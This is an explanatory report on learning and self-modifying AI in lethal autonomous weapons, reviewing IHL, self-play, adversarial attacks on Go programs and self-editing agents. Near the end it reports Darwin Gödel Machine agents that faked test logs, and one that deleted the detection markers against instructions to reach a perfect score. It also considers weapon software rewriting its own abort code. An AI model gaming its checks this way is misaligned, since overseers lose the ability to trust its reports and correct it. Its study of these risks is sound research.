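# Autonomous learning and self-improving AI in lethal autonomous weapons

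## What the weapons do and where learning can enter

An autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Older examples include warship guns that can fire on incoming missiles by themselves and small aircraft, bought by armed forces since the 1990s, that search for enemy radars and dive into them. These older weapons mostly follow rules that engineers wrote by hand. With machine learning, developers instead let software derive its rules from examples or from practice. Some learning systems now generate that practice themselves, and some rewrite parts of their own design. Such methods could change how developers make an autonomous weapon, and could also change the weapon itself after it has left the factory.

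Governments discuss these weapons, under the name "lethal autonomous weapon systems" (LAWS), within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a United Nations treaty with 128 states parties. It is a framework convention with five protocols, each on a specific kind of weapon (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*). The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In November 2026 they could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). They have given the detailed work to a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), in which national delegations negotiate draft wording. The group's December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), provisionally characterises a LAWS as a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without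 a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts if a person set the target's parameters beforehand.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, uses a similar definition and explains what triggers a strike. After activation, the weapon strikes when its sensor readings match a "target profile", such as the shape or radar signature of a type of military vehicle. This does not require artificial intelligence, and the ICRC counts mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons. Autonomy concerns who or what picks the particular target, while learning concerns where the rule for picking it came from, so a weapon can have either without the other.

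### One engagement, from activation to strike

A loitering munition is an uncrewed aircraft with a built-in warhead that circles over an area until its sensors find a target, then destroys itself in the strike. The Harpy, made by the Israeli company IAI to attack air-defence radars, is one of the oldest. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) reconstructs how it works from public documents.

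People make many choices before a Harpy flies. Engineers determine what the seeker can detect and how large the warhead is. An operator enters a route or a set of coordinates for the area to search. Someone specifies which radar frequency bands will count as a match, and someone orders the launch. IAI markets the Harpy as a weapon that needs no prior intelligence on the target radar's location.

After launch, software performs the remaining steps. It flies the Harpy to the area and circles it there, within a total endurance of about nine hours. During the search, the seeker picks up radio emissions, and the software identifies targets by comparing each emission with the stored frequency bands. When one matches, the software selects that radar as the target. The person who launched the Harpy had decided to destroy any enemy radar in that area during that period, but not which one. The munition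 then homes in on the signal and explodes. If the radar switches off first, the software can break off the dive and resume circling.

IAI's sales brochure, *MSL HARPY NG Brochure* (2025), calls this "fully autonomous". That describes what the weapon can do and is weaker evidence of how any army uses it. IAI developed a datalink for the Harpy in the early 2000s so that an operator could designate targets remotely, and Bode and Watts found no way to verify when users fly it autonomously and when an operator designates the targets.

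IAI's later Harop has a camera. Its operator sets the area, can redirect the aircraft on the way, inspects the target on video before authorising the attack, and can call the attack off if, say, a civilian walks into view. The aircraft still flies to the holding area automatically, but the operator, rather than the aircraft, now identifies and selects the target, at least when the link works and the operator has time to look.

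Selection looks simple in the Harpy because a single matching emission is enough, but when several objects match at once, the weapon must also choose among them. BAE Systems' *What is autonomous engagement* puts a separate step, target prioritisation, between identification and the final homing. A small drone running software from the company Scaleout carried out this step in a Swedish test in January 2026. According to InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль* (2026), it detected several objects on a snow-covered range, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive charge. People had defined the mission and pressed the start button, and a reserve pilot stood by without intervening. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reports that the software also depended on a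 map that people had drawn. The software therefore chose only within a set that people had laid out, though they had not specified which object in that set would come first.

### What people must judge before they activate the weapon

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, contains three rules that bear on every such strike.

- **Distinction:** attackers may direct force only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilian objects, nor at civilians unless and for as long as they take a direct part in the fighting.
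- **Proportionality:** attackers must not launch an attack if they may expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
- **Precautions:** attackers must do everything feasible to verify their targets, to keep civilian harm to a minimum, and to cancel an attack that turns out to break the other two rules.

These duties fall on people. A soldier aiming a rifle can apply them to the person in the sights, but someone launching a Harpy can judge only a category of target and an area, some hours ahead. The ICRC therefore holds that the user must be satisfied, when activating the weapon, that every strike it might make would be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active. States and lawyers disagree about when an "attack" with such a weapon legally begins, so not everyone would require this judgment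 at exactly that moment, but the user may have no further chance to make it after activation.

This kind of assessment is feasible only within tight limits on the types of target, the duration, the geographical area and the number of engagements, usually called mission parameters. It also depends on the user being able to predict what the software will treat as a match, which is fairly easy when the software uses a list of frequency bands but harder when it uses a learned model.

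### Training, weights and reward

Developers train a model to recognize a tank in a camera image because nobody can write down a rule that picks one out from every angle, in every light and under every kind of camouflage. A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called weights, and training means setting those weights.

In a simplified example with invented figures, a recogniser takes two measurements from a heat image, each between 0 and 1: how closely the hot spot resembles a tank engine, and how closely the outline resembles a tracked hull. It multiplies the first by a weight of 0.3 and the second by a weight of 0.7, adds the results, and reports an armoured vehicle if the total exceeds 0.6. A farm tractor that measures 0.9 on the engine and 0.4 on the hull gets 0.27 + 0.28 = 0.55, so the recogniser does not report it. To find the weights, developers run the recogniser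 on many images that people have labelled "tank" or "not tank", and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to reduce the errors.

Now suppose that further training moves both weights to 0.5. The same tractor gets 0.45 + 0.20 = 0.65, and the recogniser reports an armoured vehicle, even though the threshold, the permitted target type and the search area are unchanged. Real models have millions of weights or more, which no person sets individually, so an engineer cannot work out the effect of a change by hand, as we can here, and has to test the model again.

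Reinforcement learning replaces the labelled examples with trial and error. The system acts, usually in a simulator, and a formula turns the result into a number called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights so that actions that led to a high total reward become more likely. For simulated air combat, the formula might add points for getting behind the opponent and subtract points for hitting the ground. In self-play, the opponent is a copy of the same system, so it improves along with the learner, and nobody has to collect recordings of human pilots.

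This kind of learning uses no supplied data, but people still write the reward formula and build the simulator, and mistakes in either one affect what the system learns. If an error in the simulated physics allows an impossible turn that earns reward, training will reinforce it.

Any learned model can fail when conditions in use differ from those in training or testing, a problem known as distribution shift. A recogniser trained on images of tanks in summer fields may do badly in snow. Bode and Watts describe weapons with this weakness as "brittle", meaning that they work reliably only in surroundings that closely match their training data, and note that militaries often struggle to obtain enough accurate data. War makes the problem worse because the enemy has reason to cause the shift deliberately with decoys, new camouflage or false signals. Systems trained in simulation also face the simulation-to-reality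 gap, a form of distribution shift in which performance drops when the learned behaviour is transferred to a physical machine with worn parts and noisy sensors.

### Five cases

When training ends, developers can freeze the model, which fixes its weights, or allow in-use learning, which changes the weapon's behaviour after deployment. There are five cases, depending on this choice, where the training experience comes from, and whether the software can redesign itself.

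Real weapons are hard to sort into these cases because manufacturers advertise what a weapon does far more readily than how they trained it. The Turkish company STM has advertised the Kargu-2, a small loitering munition, as using machine learning to strike fixed and moving targets. Developers normally train image recognisers on labelled pictures and then freeze them, so the Kargu-2 plausibly fits the first case, but this is only a guess. Felstead (2026) reported in *Saab unveils its AIFPA, working with its own AI agents* that the Swedish manufacturer Saab has flown the Gripen E fighter with its own AI agents (programs that choose one action after another) since 2025. These agents fit the second case if they learned in a simulator and Saab froze them before flight.

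Analysts suspect an example of the third case. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, relayed their warnings that Russia sends jet-powered attack drones over Ukraine in daylight, when they are less effective, to train and calibrate autonomous systems for later attacks. The analysts inferred this purpose but did not observe an updated model. The examples for the last two cases are hypothetical.

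| Case | How the weapon gets its behaviour | Example | Is it still the weapon that was tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Collected data, then frozen | Developers train the model on data that people gathered, then fix the weights | Kargu-2 (probable) | Yes |
| 2. Self-generated experience, then frozen | The system practises in simulation, then developers fix the weights | Gripen E with Saab's agents (if they learned in simulation and Saab froze them) | Yes |
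| 3. Updated between missions | Developers, or an automatic process, retrain the model on data from earlier missions | Russian attack drones (if the analysts are right) | Only until the next update; people can test each new version before use |
| 4. Updated during a mission | The weights change while the weapon is active | Hypothetical: a munition that adjusts its radar recogniser while it circles | No, and there is no pause in which to test it |
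| 5. Redesigns its own code or training procedure | Software rewrites the program that trains or runs the model | Hypothetical: a drone that rewrites its own target-ranking code | Depends on whether the rewriting happens in the laboratory or in the weapon |

Cases 1 and 2 differ in how people make the weapon. A tester would look for gaps in the photographs if the model learned from collected data, and for flaws in the simulator or the reward if it learned from simulated practice. Both methods produce a fixed file that engineers can copy and test for months, and the weapon flies with the same file they tested. A frozen weapon can still be unpredictable, because the same weights can give a bad answer to an input that no tester thought of. A frozen model with a memory can also adapt during a flight, responding differently at the end from how it did at the start. Testers can at least exercise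 that memory in advance, because the rules that govern it stay the same.

In cases 3 and 4, the weapon can change after engineers have tested it. An expendable munition is usually gone after its mission, so learning between missions has to happen across the fleet, with the next batch carrying the new weights. Before that batch is used, people have time to compare the new version with the old one and, if the change calls for it, repeat the legal review (a state's check that it could lawfully use the weapon). But an army under pressure could send new weights to its drones overnight with hardly any checks.

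An update during a mission removes the interval. Bode and Watts quote the researcher Arthur Holland Michel, who says real-time adjustment is gaining favour as a way to improve performance in complex environments, but warns that the system may acquire untested behaviours. Limits on the mission do not fully solve this. The GGE's draft would have states prevent a system from significantly modifying its mission parameters by itself, "including through real-time machine learning", but in the toy recogniser example the tractor became a target without any change to those parameters.

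Learning in flight is also difficult in practice, at least for a munition that works alone. No one is on board to label the last object as a tank or a tractor, and the munition is destroyed in its own strike, so it can't learn from the result. The correction would have to come from elsewhere, perhaps from another drone that observes the strike or from patterns in the sensor data. A reusable aircraft has more opportunity to learn this way than a Harpy would.

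Case 5 can occur in a developer's laboratory or inside a deployed weapon. In the laboratory, software might rewrite the code that trains a target recogniser, run the new training and keep whichever version scores best. Engineers may then struggle to explain the resulting design, but they can still freeze it and test it like any other, and the fielded weapon behaves as in case 1 or 2. If the rewriting happens inside a deployed weapon, the program itself changes along with its weights. Unless the designers have prevented it, the software could rewrite the code that enforces the search area or carries out an operator's command to abort.

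## Laboratory experiments on learning without supplied data

A system that learns from experience it generates itself still needs a way to score that experience. This method first exceeded human performance in board games, where the rules provide the score instantly and without error. Later researchers had to find substitutes for the rules, as would anyone training a weapon this way.

### Self-play in board games

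In Go, two players take turns placing stones to surround territory. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016. These versions first studied thousands of games between human amateurs and professionals (Silver and Hassabis, 2017, *AlphaGo Zero*). *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a later version, AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games. It started with random weights and trained only against itself.

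AlphaGo Zero uses a single neural network, a model with many layers of weights. Given a board position, the network outputs a probability p for each possible move and a value v, which predicts the result on a scale from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win).

Before each move, the program simulates 1,600 continuations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. At each step, it follows the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average value of the positions the search has already reached through that move. U is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has tried it. The bonus favours promising moves that the search has rarely tried. When a continuation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it and the program updates the averages along the path. After the last continuation, the program turns the number of times it tried each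 available move into a new set of move probabilities, π, and picks its move from them.

These searched probabilities usually favour much stronger moves than the network's first guess, and the program learns from the difference. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner, which gives a result z of +1 or −1 for each player. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights θ to reduce

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

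The first term grows when the network forecasts the wrong result, and the second grows when its move probabilities differ from those of the search. The third keeps the weights small. In an invented example, the network gives a move a probability of 0.2 and the position a value of 0.2. The search then sends 960 of its 1,600 continuations through that move, a share of 0.6, and the player goes on to win. Training pulls the probability towards 0.6 and the value towards 1. The adjusted network makes the next search stronger, which produces better games for further training, and the cycle repeats.

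AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. After 36 hours it overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0. A second, larger network trained for 40 days on 29 million games and beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. AlphaGo Master had won all 60 of its online games against the strongest human professionals.

Silver and Schrittwieser's team also trained an identical network on expert human games. That network was better at predicting human experts' moves, but the self-taught player beat it within the first day of training. Self-play had led to good moves that people would not have made. This is desirable in a game, but it makes a weapon's software harder for the user to predict.

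Two months later, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) applied almost the same procedure to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, training a separate copy of the program, AlphaZero, for each game. In 100-game matches, the chess copy beat the leading program Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. The shogi copy won 90 games against the champion program Elmo, drew 2 and lost 8, and the Go copy beat the three-day AlphaGo Zero by 60 to 40. The programs ran on different hardware, so the scores do not isolate the effect of the learning method. Still, *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, credits AlphaZero as the first to show that a game program could be both general and strong.

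AlphaZero used 5,000 specialised chips to play 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours, or roughly 1,400 games a second. No physical machine could practise at that rate, so a weapon trained on anything like this scale would have to do nearly all its learning in simulation.

People had also supplied more than the word "zero" suggests. Silver and Hubert's team list what they gave AlphaZero:

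- the complete rules, which the search used to work out the position after each move and to score finished games
- a network structure and encoding matched to the grid of the board and the way pieces move
- the typical number of legal moves, which set the amount of random exploration
- a maximum game length.

The rules matter most here because they simulate chess perfectly. A knight moves in training exactly as it does in a tournament, so there is no simulation-to-reality gap.

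### Language models that write their own exercises

Unlike games, most useful tasks don't have rules that determine a winner. By 2025, developers were using reinforcement learning to improve reasoning in large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text to produce text. They rewarded the model when its final answer to a mathematics or programming problem was correct. But people still had to collect the problems and the correct answers.

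In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had one model invent programming problems as the proposer and attempt them as the solver. An ordinary Python interpreter, the software that runs Python programs, checked the results.

Each problem consists of a program, an input and the output. For example, if the program doubles a number and adds one, and the input is 3, the interpreter runs it and gets 7. The researchers can hide any one of these parts from the solver, which may then have to predict the 7 from the program and the 3, find an input that produces 7, or write the program from several input-output pairs and a short description. The interpreter can check the answer in every case. When the solver has to find an input, the interpreter runs the program on the proposed number and accepts any number that gives the right output.

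The solver gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds over several attempts. If the solver always succeeds or always fails, the proposer gets nothing. Otherwise it gets 1 minus the success rate, so a problem solved in two attempts out of eight earns 0.75 and one solved in six earns 0.25. This pushes the proposer towards problems that the solver can only just manage, and the target moves as the solver improves. (The system also loses points for badly formatted answers.)

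A problem enters training only if its program runs in the interpreter without an error, does not call certain risky software packages, and gives the same output when run twice. Zhao and colleagues left out programs with random results because checking answers to them is much harder.

The main experiment started from Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, an existing model with about seven billion weights. Training raised the average of its coding and mathematics scores from 40.2 to 50.4. Open-Reasoner-Zero, the best comparable model trained on problems collected by people, used 57,000 of them and scored 48.6. Most of the gain came in mathematics, where the score rose from 23.9 to 39.1 although the model had practised only on code.

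The model that Zhao and colleagues trained without supplied data had the higher average score, but several models trained on human-collected mathematics problems did better at mathematics, the best scoring 45.8. In coding, it led the best model trained on collected coding problems by only 0.3 points. With a different starting model, Llama-3.1-8B, the method raised the average from 16.0 to 19.2, while training on collected problems raised it to 20.5. Larger starting models gained more, 5.7 points with three billion weights and 13.2 with fourteen billion. Self-generated practice can therefore match or beat collected problems in some conditions, but its benefit depends heavily on what the model could do beforehand.

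The interpreter also checked only the answers, so the reward for correct answers did not discourage worrying passages in the reasoning. Zhao and colleagues found that the Llama version occasionally wrote such passages, which they called an "uh-oh moment".

### When the model checks itself

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) dropped the outside checker. It separately trained two copies of one pretrained model, a Challenger that proposed questions and a Solver that answered them. The Challenger received a higher reward for questions near the edge of the Solver's ability. This raised the scores of Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-weight model, by 6.49 points on mathematics tests and 7.54 points on general reasoning tests.

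No interpreter checks the answers, so the Solver answers each question several times and the most common answer is treated as correct. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which builds on R-Zero, defines the Challenger's reward as 1 − 2|m − ½|, where m is the share of answers that match the most common one. If five out of ten answers match, the reward is 1; if nine match, it is 0.2; and if all ten match, it is 0. The reward measures how unsure the Solver is, which may be a poor guide to what it needs to learn. For instance, the visual-agent work aims to teach a model when to use software tools, but a question can confuse a model without requiring any tool.

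A worse problem is that the most common answer can be wrong. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) cites earlier findings of "self-consistent illusions", in which a model that supervises itself settles on wrong answers, gives them confidently and cannot detect the mistake. To counter this, the paper uses several solvers and rewards questions on which they disagree. One model's biases are then less likely to be accepted as correct, although solvers that share a bias can still agree on the same wrong answer.

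Other successors tried to replace the interpreter in new kinds of task. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains agents that answer questions by searching for information. Its proposer writes questions that need different numbers of look-ups. As the solver improves, easy questions earn the proposer less reward, so it moves to harder ones. No person writes the training questions or answers, but the method relies on an external search environment and therefore on existing documents. *G-Zero* (2026) extends self-play to open-ended writing, where there may be no single correct answer, and *J-Zero* (2026) adds a Judge to the Challenger and Solver. A judge can score many more kinds of answer than an interpreter can, but someone has to establish that its scores are correct.

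| System | Starting point | What generates the practice | What scores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero | Random weights | Games against itself | The rules of the game |
| Absolute Zero | Pretrained language model | Programs the model writes | A Python interpreter |
| R-Zero | Pretrained language model | Questions from a Challenger | The Solver's most common answer |
| Dr. Zero | Pretrained language model | Questions from a proposer | Feedback that relies on a search environment |

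People wrote the reward formula in every row of the table. The last three rows also use models pretrained on a great deal of human data, since "zero data" refers only to the additional training. *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026), a Stanford dissertation, lists this reliance on a finite stock of human-made data among the main limits on current systems. Yang reduces the reliance by having a model generate extra training text, but the method still starts with a fixed quantity of human text.

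Scoring was already difficult in the early 1980s, when the program EURISKO could rewrite its own problem-solving rules but depended on its user to interpret the results and throw out the bad ones. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recounts this history and argues that self-improving systems still lack sufficiently robust ways to evaluate and verify their own changes. Systems that edit their own code have the same need.

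### What could score a weapon's choices

For some of a weapon's tasks, a simulator could score the system's attempts, as the Python interpreter did for Zhao and colleagues. It can measure how far a munition lands from its aim point, whether an aircraft got behind its opponent, or how many drones in a group crossed a defended area. Developers of air-combat and drone-racing systems already train them on such scores. Engineers can correct errors in the simulated physics by comparing it with measurements from real flights.

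In a simulator, a figure is a civilian because a programmer gave it that label. A figure walking across a field with a long object on one shoulder could be a farmer with a pipe or a fighter with a rocket launcher, and the simulator will return whichever answer the programmer chose. Software that practises on a million such scenes will get better at reproducing the programmer's assumptions about how fighters look and move. The practice can't show that those assumptions hold in a particular war, where whether someone is a civilian may depend on facts that the weapon's sensors can't detect. The right answer can also change within minutes if a civilian joins the fighting or stops taking part.

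Proportionality is harder still. A developer could write a reward that adds 10 points for destroying an enemy vehicle and subtracts 4 for each civilian killed. The software would then learn to destroy a vehicle if the strike would kill two civilians, which still earns 2 points, but not if it would kill three. It might apply this rule very consistently, but no number of simulated strikes could establish that 4 was the right penalty, or that a vehicle is worth the same on a quiet road as at a bridge the enemy is about to cross.

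Results from real strikes would not fill the gap either, because proportionality depends on what the attackers expected before the strike. A weapon that learned only from body counts would learn to treat a reckless strike as a success if it killed nobody by luck, and a careful strike as a failure if it killed people whom no reasonable check would have found.

R-Zero uses agreement among the model's own answers in place of known correct answers, which looks especially dangerous in a weapon. If ten runs of a target recogniser all class a figure in a field as a fighter, they may all be making the same error. In mathematics, researchers can discover such an error afterwards by testing the model on problems with known answers. After a strike, the evidence may have been destroyed, and anyone who could identify the person may be dead or on the other side of the front line.

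Military lawyers could label a large set of scenarios, and developers could train a judge model on them. That might be worth doing, but it would again rely on supplied data, and the model's judgments would still be in doubt in situations the lawyers did not think of. It would also build in one legal view on questions where lawyers disagree.

The laboratory results suggest that self-generated practice is a plausible way to train a weapon to fly, evade and home in on a target, but a poor way to teach it whom it may lawfully attack. A developer could combine such practice with a target recogniser trained on labelled images and a human decision to strike. Even then, if the simulator rewards fast attacks, training will favour approaches that leave the operator less time to inspect the target or call off the strike, unless the developer also scores that time.

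### Weak opponents that beat a superhuman program

Even a perfect score does not guarantee dependable behaviour. In principle, self-play should produce a player with few exploitable weaknesses, because its opponent improves along with it and takes advantage of mistakes. In idealised versions of the method, play provably converges to a Nash equilibrium, which in a game like Go means a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

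Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, which learns by self-play much as AlphaZero did. They trained attacking programs against frozen copies of KataGo. Each attacker could feed any position to KataGo's network and see its output, but could not see the weights. It learned only from its own moves, so that it would find ways to beat KataGo instead of imitating it. Because an attacker that loses every game learns little, it first played older, weaker versions of KataGo, then stronger ones that searched further ahead.

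The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. After the researchers added a rule against such passes, the attacker lost all 1,000 of its games.

Repeating the training against the patched version produced a different attack. The new attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounds and captures it. It won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo playing without search. It also won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched version examining 4,096 positions a move, a setting at which KataGo plays well above the best humans. When KataGo examined ten million positions a move, which can take over an hour on good consumer hardware, it still lost 72% of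 50 games. Training this attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

The attacker is a bad Go player and loses to human amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. KataGo typically put its own chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and often changed that forecast only one move before the capture.

One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the ring attack by studying the attacker's games and then, without computer assistance, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server more than 90% of the time. The researcher even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have since used the attack against several other leading Go programs.

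KataGo had been public since 2019, and enthusiasts and professionals had used it widely. It had years of strong results against ordinary opponents, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before.

### Attempts at defence

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which a ring attack was under way. By May 2023 the original attacker could not win any of 50 games against a new version that examined only 32 positions a move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved versions. It won 47% of 400 games against KataGo at 4,096 positions a move, using a slightly different form of the same trick.

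Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly, and newly trained attackers beat all of them. The first was extra practice on attack positions, which later versions of KataGo had received. The second put a KataGo network through nine rounds in which an attacker searched for a weakness and the defender then trained against it. The third replaced the type of network that most Go programs use with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently, in case the usual network's structure caused the weakness.

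| Defence | Positions the defender examined per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from attack positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Practice from attack positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence (a different attacker) | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The attacker that won 91% of its games used a new trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and the rules then stop it from recapturing. The other attacks were variations on the ring. They would look similar to people, but a program that had learned to stop one variation often failed against the next. The attacker that won 81% of its games was trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the defender.

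The defences did help. The same attacker won only 4% of games when the defender examined 4,096 positions a move, and defending against any fixed, known attack took little compute. But the defences failed against an opponent that adapted. Because changing the network did not remove the weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training causes it. A player that trains only against copies of itself may never meet the situations that would reveal a misunderstanding they share.

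A weapon's enemy adapts, and has more to gain than a Go player. It might recover a munition that failed to explode, extract the software and run it in a simulator against thousands of decoy shapes or flight paths. An inexpensive object or a manoeuvre that triggers the blunder would be enough, even if the enemy had no good weapons of its own. Because every munition in a batch carries the same frozen weights, a trick that works on one would probably work on the rest. It could waste a munition or draw it towards something its user never meant to hit. If the software were as overconfident as KataGo, the operator's screen would not show that anything was wrong.

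The win rates may not carry over to weapons. The attackers in Go could play as many games as they liked and query an exact copy of their victim, while encryption or a self-destruct mechanism might deny an enemy this access to a weapon's software. Real decoys also cost money and have to work in wind and rain. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs could be unusually vulnerable. On the other hand, Go has fixed rules, a small set of legal moves and complete information, and Tseng and colleagues expect robustness to be harder to achieve in more open-ended settings. The experiments show that a high average score against ordinary opponents is weak evidence of how a system will perform against a hostile one, but they do not provide an estimate of how often a weapon would fail.

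Tseng and colleagues' suggestions include training against a much larger collection of attacks and against a varied population of opponents. In their nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as the defence. They also suggest continuing to update the defender while opponents are still looking for a weakness. This is reasonable to try with a Go program, but in a weapon it would be in-use learning, with all the problems that creates for testers.

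## Laboratory experiments on systems that change their own design

AlphaGo Zero and Absolute Zero changed only their weights, not the human-written programs around them. Other experiments let software alter more of its own design. Researchers call many of these experiments "self-improvement", a term that covers three different things. A system can change its own weights, sometimes also choosing its own training data and settings. It can keep its weights fixed and change the code around them. Or an AI can help people build the next AI without changing itself.

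Ren and colleagues describe an AI agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's weights and Σ is the "scaffold" around the model, meaning its standing instructions, memory, tools and control logic. Changing the weights usually takes longer and affects all of the agent's behaviour, while changing the scaffold is typically quick and easy to reverse. Even a small change to the scaffold can have large effects. Suppose a drone attacks only after its recogniser has reported a tank in three consecutive video frames. Reducing three to one would leave the weights unchanged, but the drone would then attack even if the recogniser mistook something else for a tank in a single frame.

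### From proof to testing

In principle, a system could avoid bad changes by proving that each one is good before making it. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, worked out how such a system would operate. Its starting software has a part that acts in the world and a part that searches for proofs. The search begins from axioms that describe the hardware, the software itself, the environment as far as anyone knows it, and a utility function to maximise, typically

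u = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)],

the total reward the machine can expect from the present time t to the end of its life at T.

The searcher looks for a rewrite and a proof that switching to it now gives a higher u than keeping the current code. Keeping the current code includes the option of finding a better rewrite later, so the proof must also show that waiting is not worthwhile. Once it finds both, the machine runs the rewrite, which may replace any part of the software, including the proof searcher.

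The machine must ignore any change that it can't prove to be an improvement, whether because its axioms are too weak or because it runs out of time. In practice, this rules out nearly every change. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to a programming agent. The effect depends on how the model was trained and what the task is, so a tool that seems bound to help may suit one setup and confuse the agent in another. Nobody has axioms from which to derive the effect. A weapon's axioms would also have to cover weather, sensor noise and an enemy who is trying to make them false.

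Even a valid proof would only be as good as the utility function. A Gödel machine given the earlier reward, which traded civilian deaths against destroyed vehicles, would look for provably better ways to maximize it.

Working systems make a change, run the new version on a set of tests, and use the score to decide what to build on. This lets them use changes that nobody can prove are improvements, but it also rewards changes that score well for the wrong reasons.

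### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and Hu's team, from the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and the company Sakana AI, built a programming agent that edits its own Python code. The agent runs on a frozen language model, so only the code around the model changes. It starts with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files.

The system keeps an archive of agents, which at first contains only the starting one. Each round has four steps:

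1. The system picks a parent from the archive. Agents with high scores and few offspring have the best chance, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results and proposes a feature that might help.
3. The parent writes that feature into a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks, and more if it does well. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores below its parent.

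Keeping weaker agents was useful. The best agent's ancestors included two that scored lower than their own parents, and a system that built only on the latest version did worse. A system in which the original agent made all the edits also did worse, which indicates that the edited agents had become better at editing.

After 80 rounds, the best agents could view a few lines of a file and replace a single piece of text. They could also make several attempts at a problem and have a model choose among them. The team measured the effect on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages.

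| Test | Starting agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench, after switching to a newer model (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, after switching to another model (o3-mini) | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, with the agent evolved on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot, 50 tasks used during the run | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |
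| Polyglot, with the agent evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |

The gains mostly carried over to other models and tasks, so the agents had not merely adapted to one test. But on Polyglot the improvement was 24 points on the tasks that guided the selection and 16.5 points on the full set. Choosing the highest-scoring of many versions favors lucky ones, so the winner's score tends to be too high. The first SWE-bench row has the same problem because its tasks also guided the selection.

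People chose the tests, wrote the rules for running the archive and confined the agents to isolated environments with time limits. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. The gains are more informative than the final scores, because newer models do well on such tests with much simpler scaffolds.

### A perfect score from deleting the evidence

Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* reports that the agents sometimes wrote fake logs of passing software tests when they had run no tests. The fake logs then became part of the model's input, and the model carried on as though its code had passed.

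Zhang and colleagues tried to make the system fix this itself. They had the agent's code insert special markers in the log whenever it really used a tool, so if the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a log. Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks and received a score from 0 to 2, with higher scores for fewer faked logs.

In 150 rounds, one agent legitimately reached a score of 1.67 out of 2.0. Its lineage had developed ways to recognise and handle fake tool reports, such as removing them from the text. Another agent reached the full 2.0 after only two modifications, without solving the underlying problem. It had removed the code that inserted the markers, despite an instruction not to change them, so the check detected no fake reports.

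The agent that cheated scored higher than the one that didn't, so a developer who picked the top-scoring version would have chosen the cheating agent. This happened even though the researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, which cheated more often when they could see it. The researchers caught this case by reading the archive's record of the change. That is a good safeguard when the change is a few dozen lines long and someone is looking for problems, but when a process produces thousands of versions, most will go unread.

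This was a single run on three tasks, so it provides little evidence of how often such cheating happens. If deleting a marker raises the score, selection will favour the version that deletes it, even without any intention to deceive.

### Editing the procedure that makes the edits

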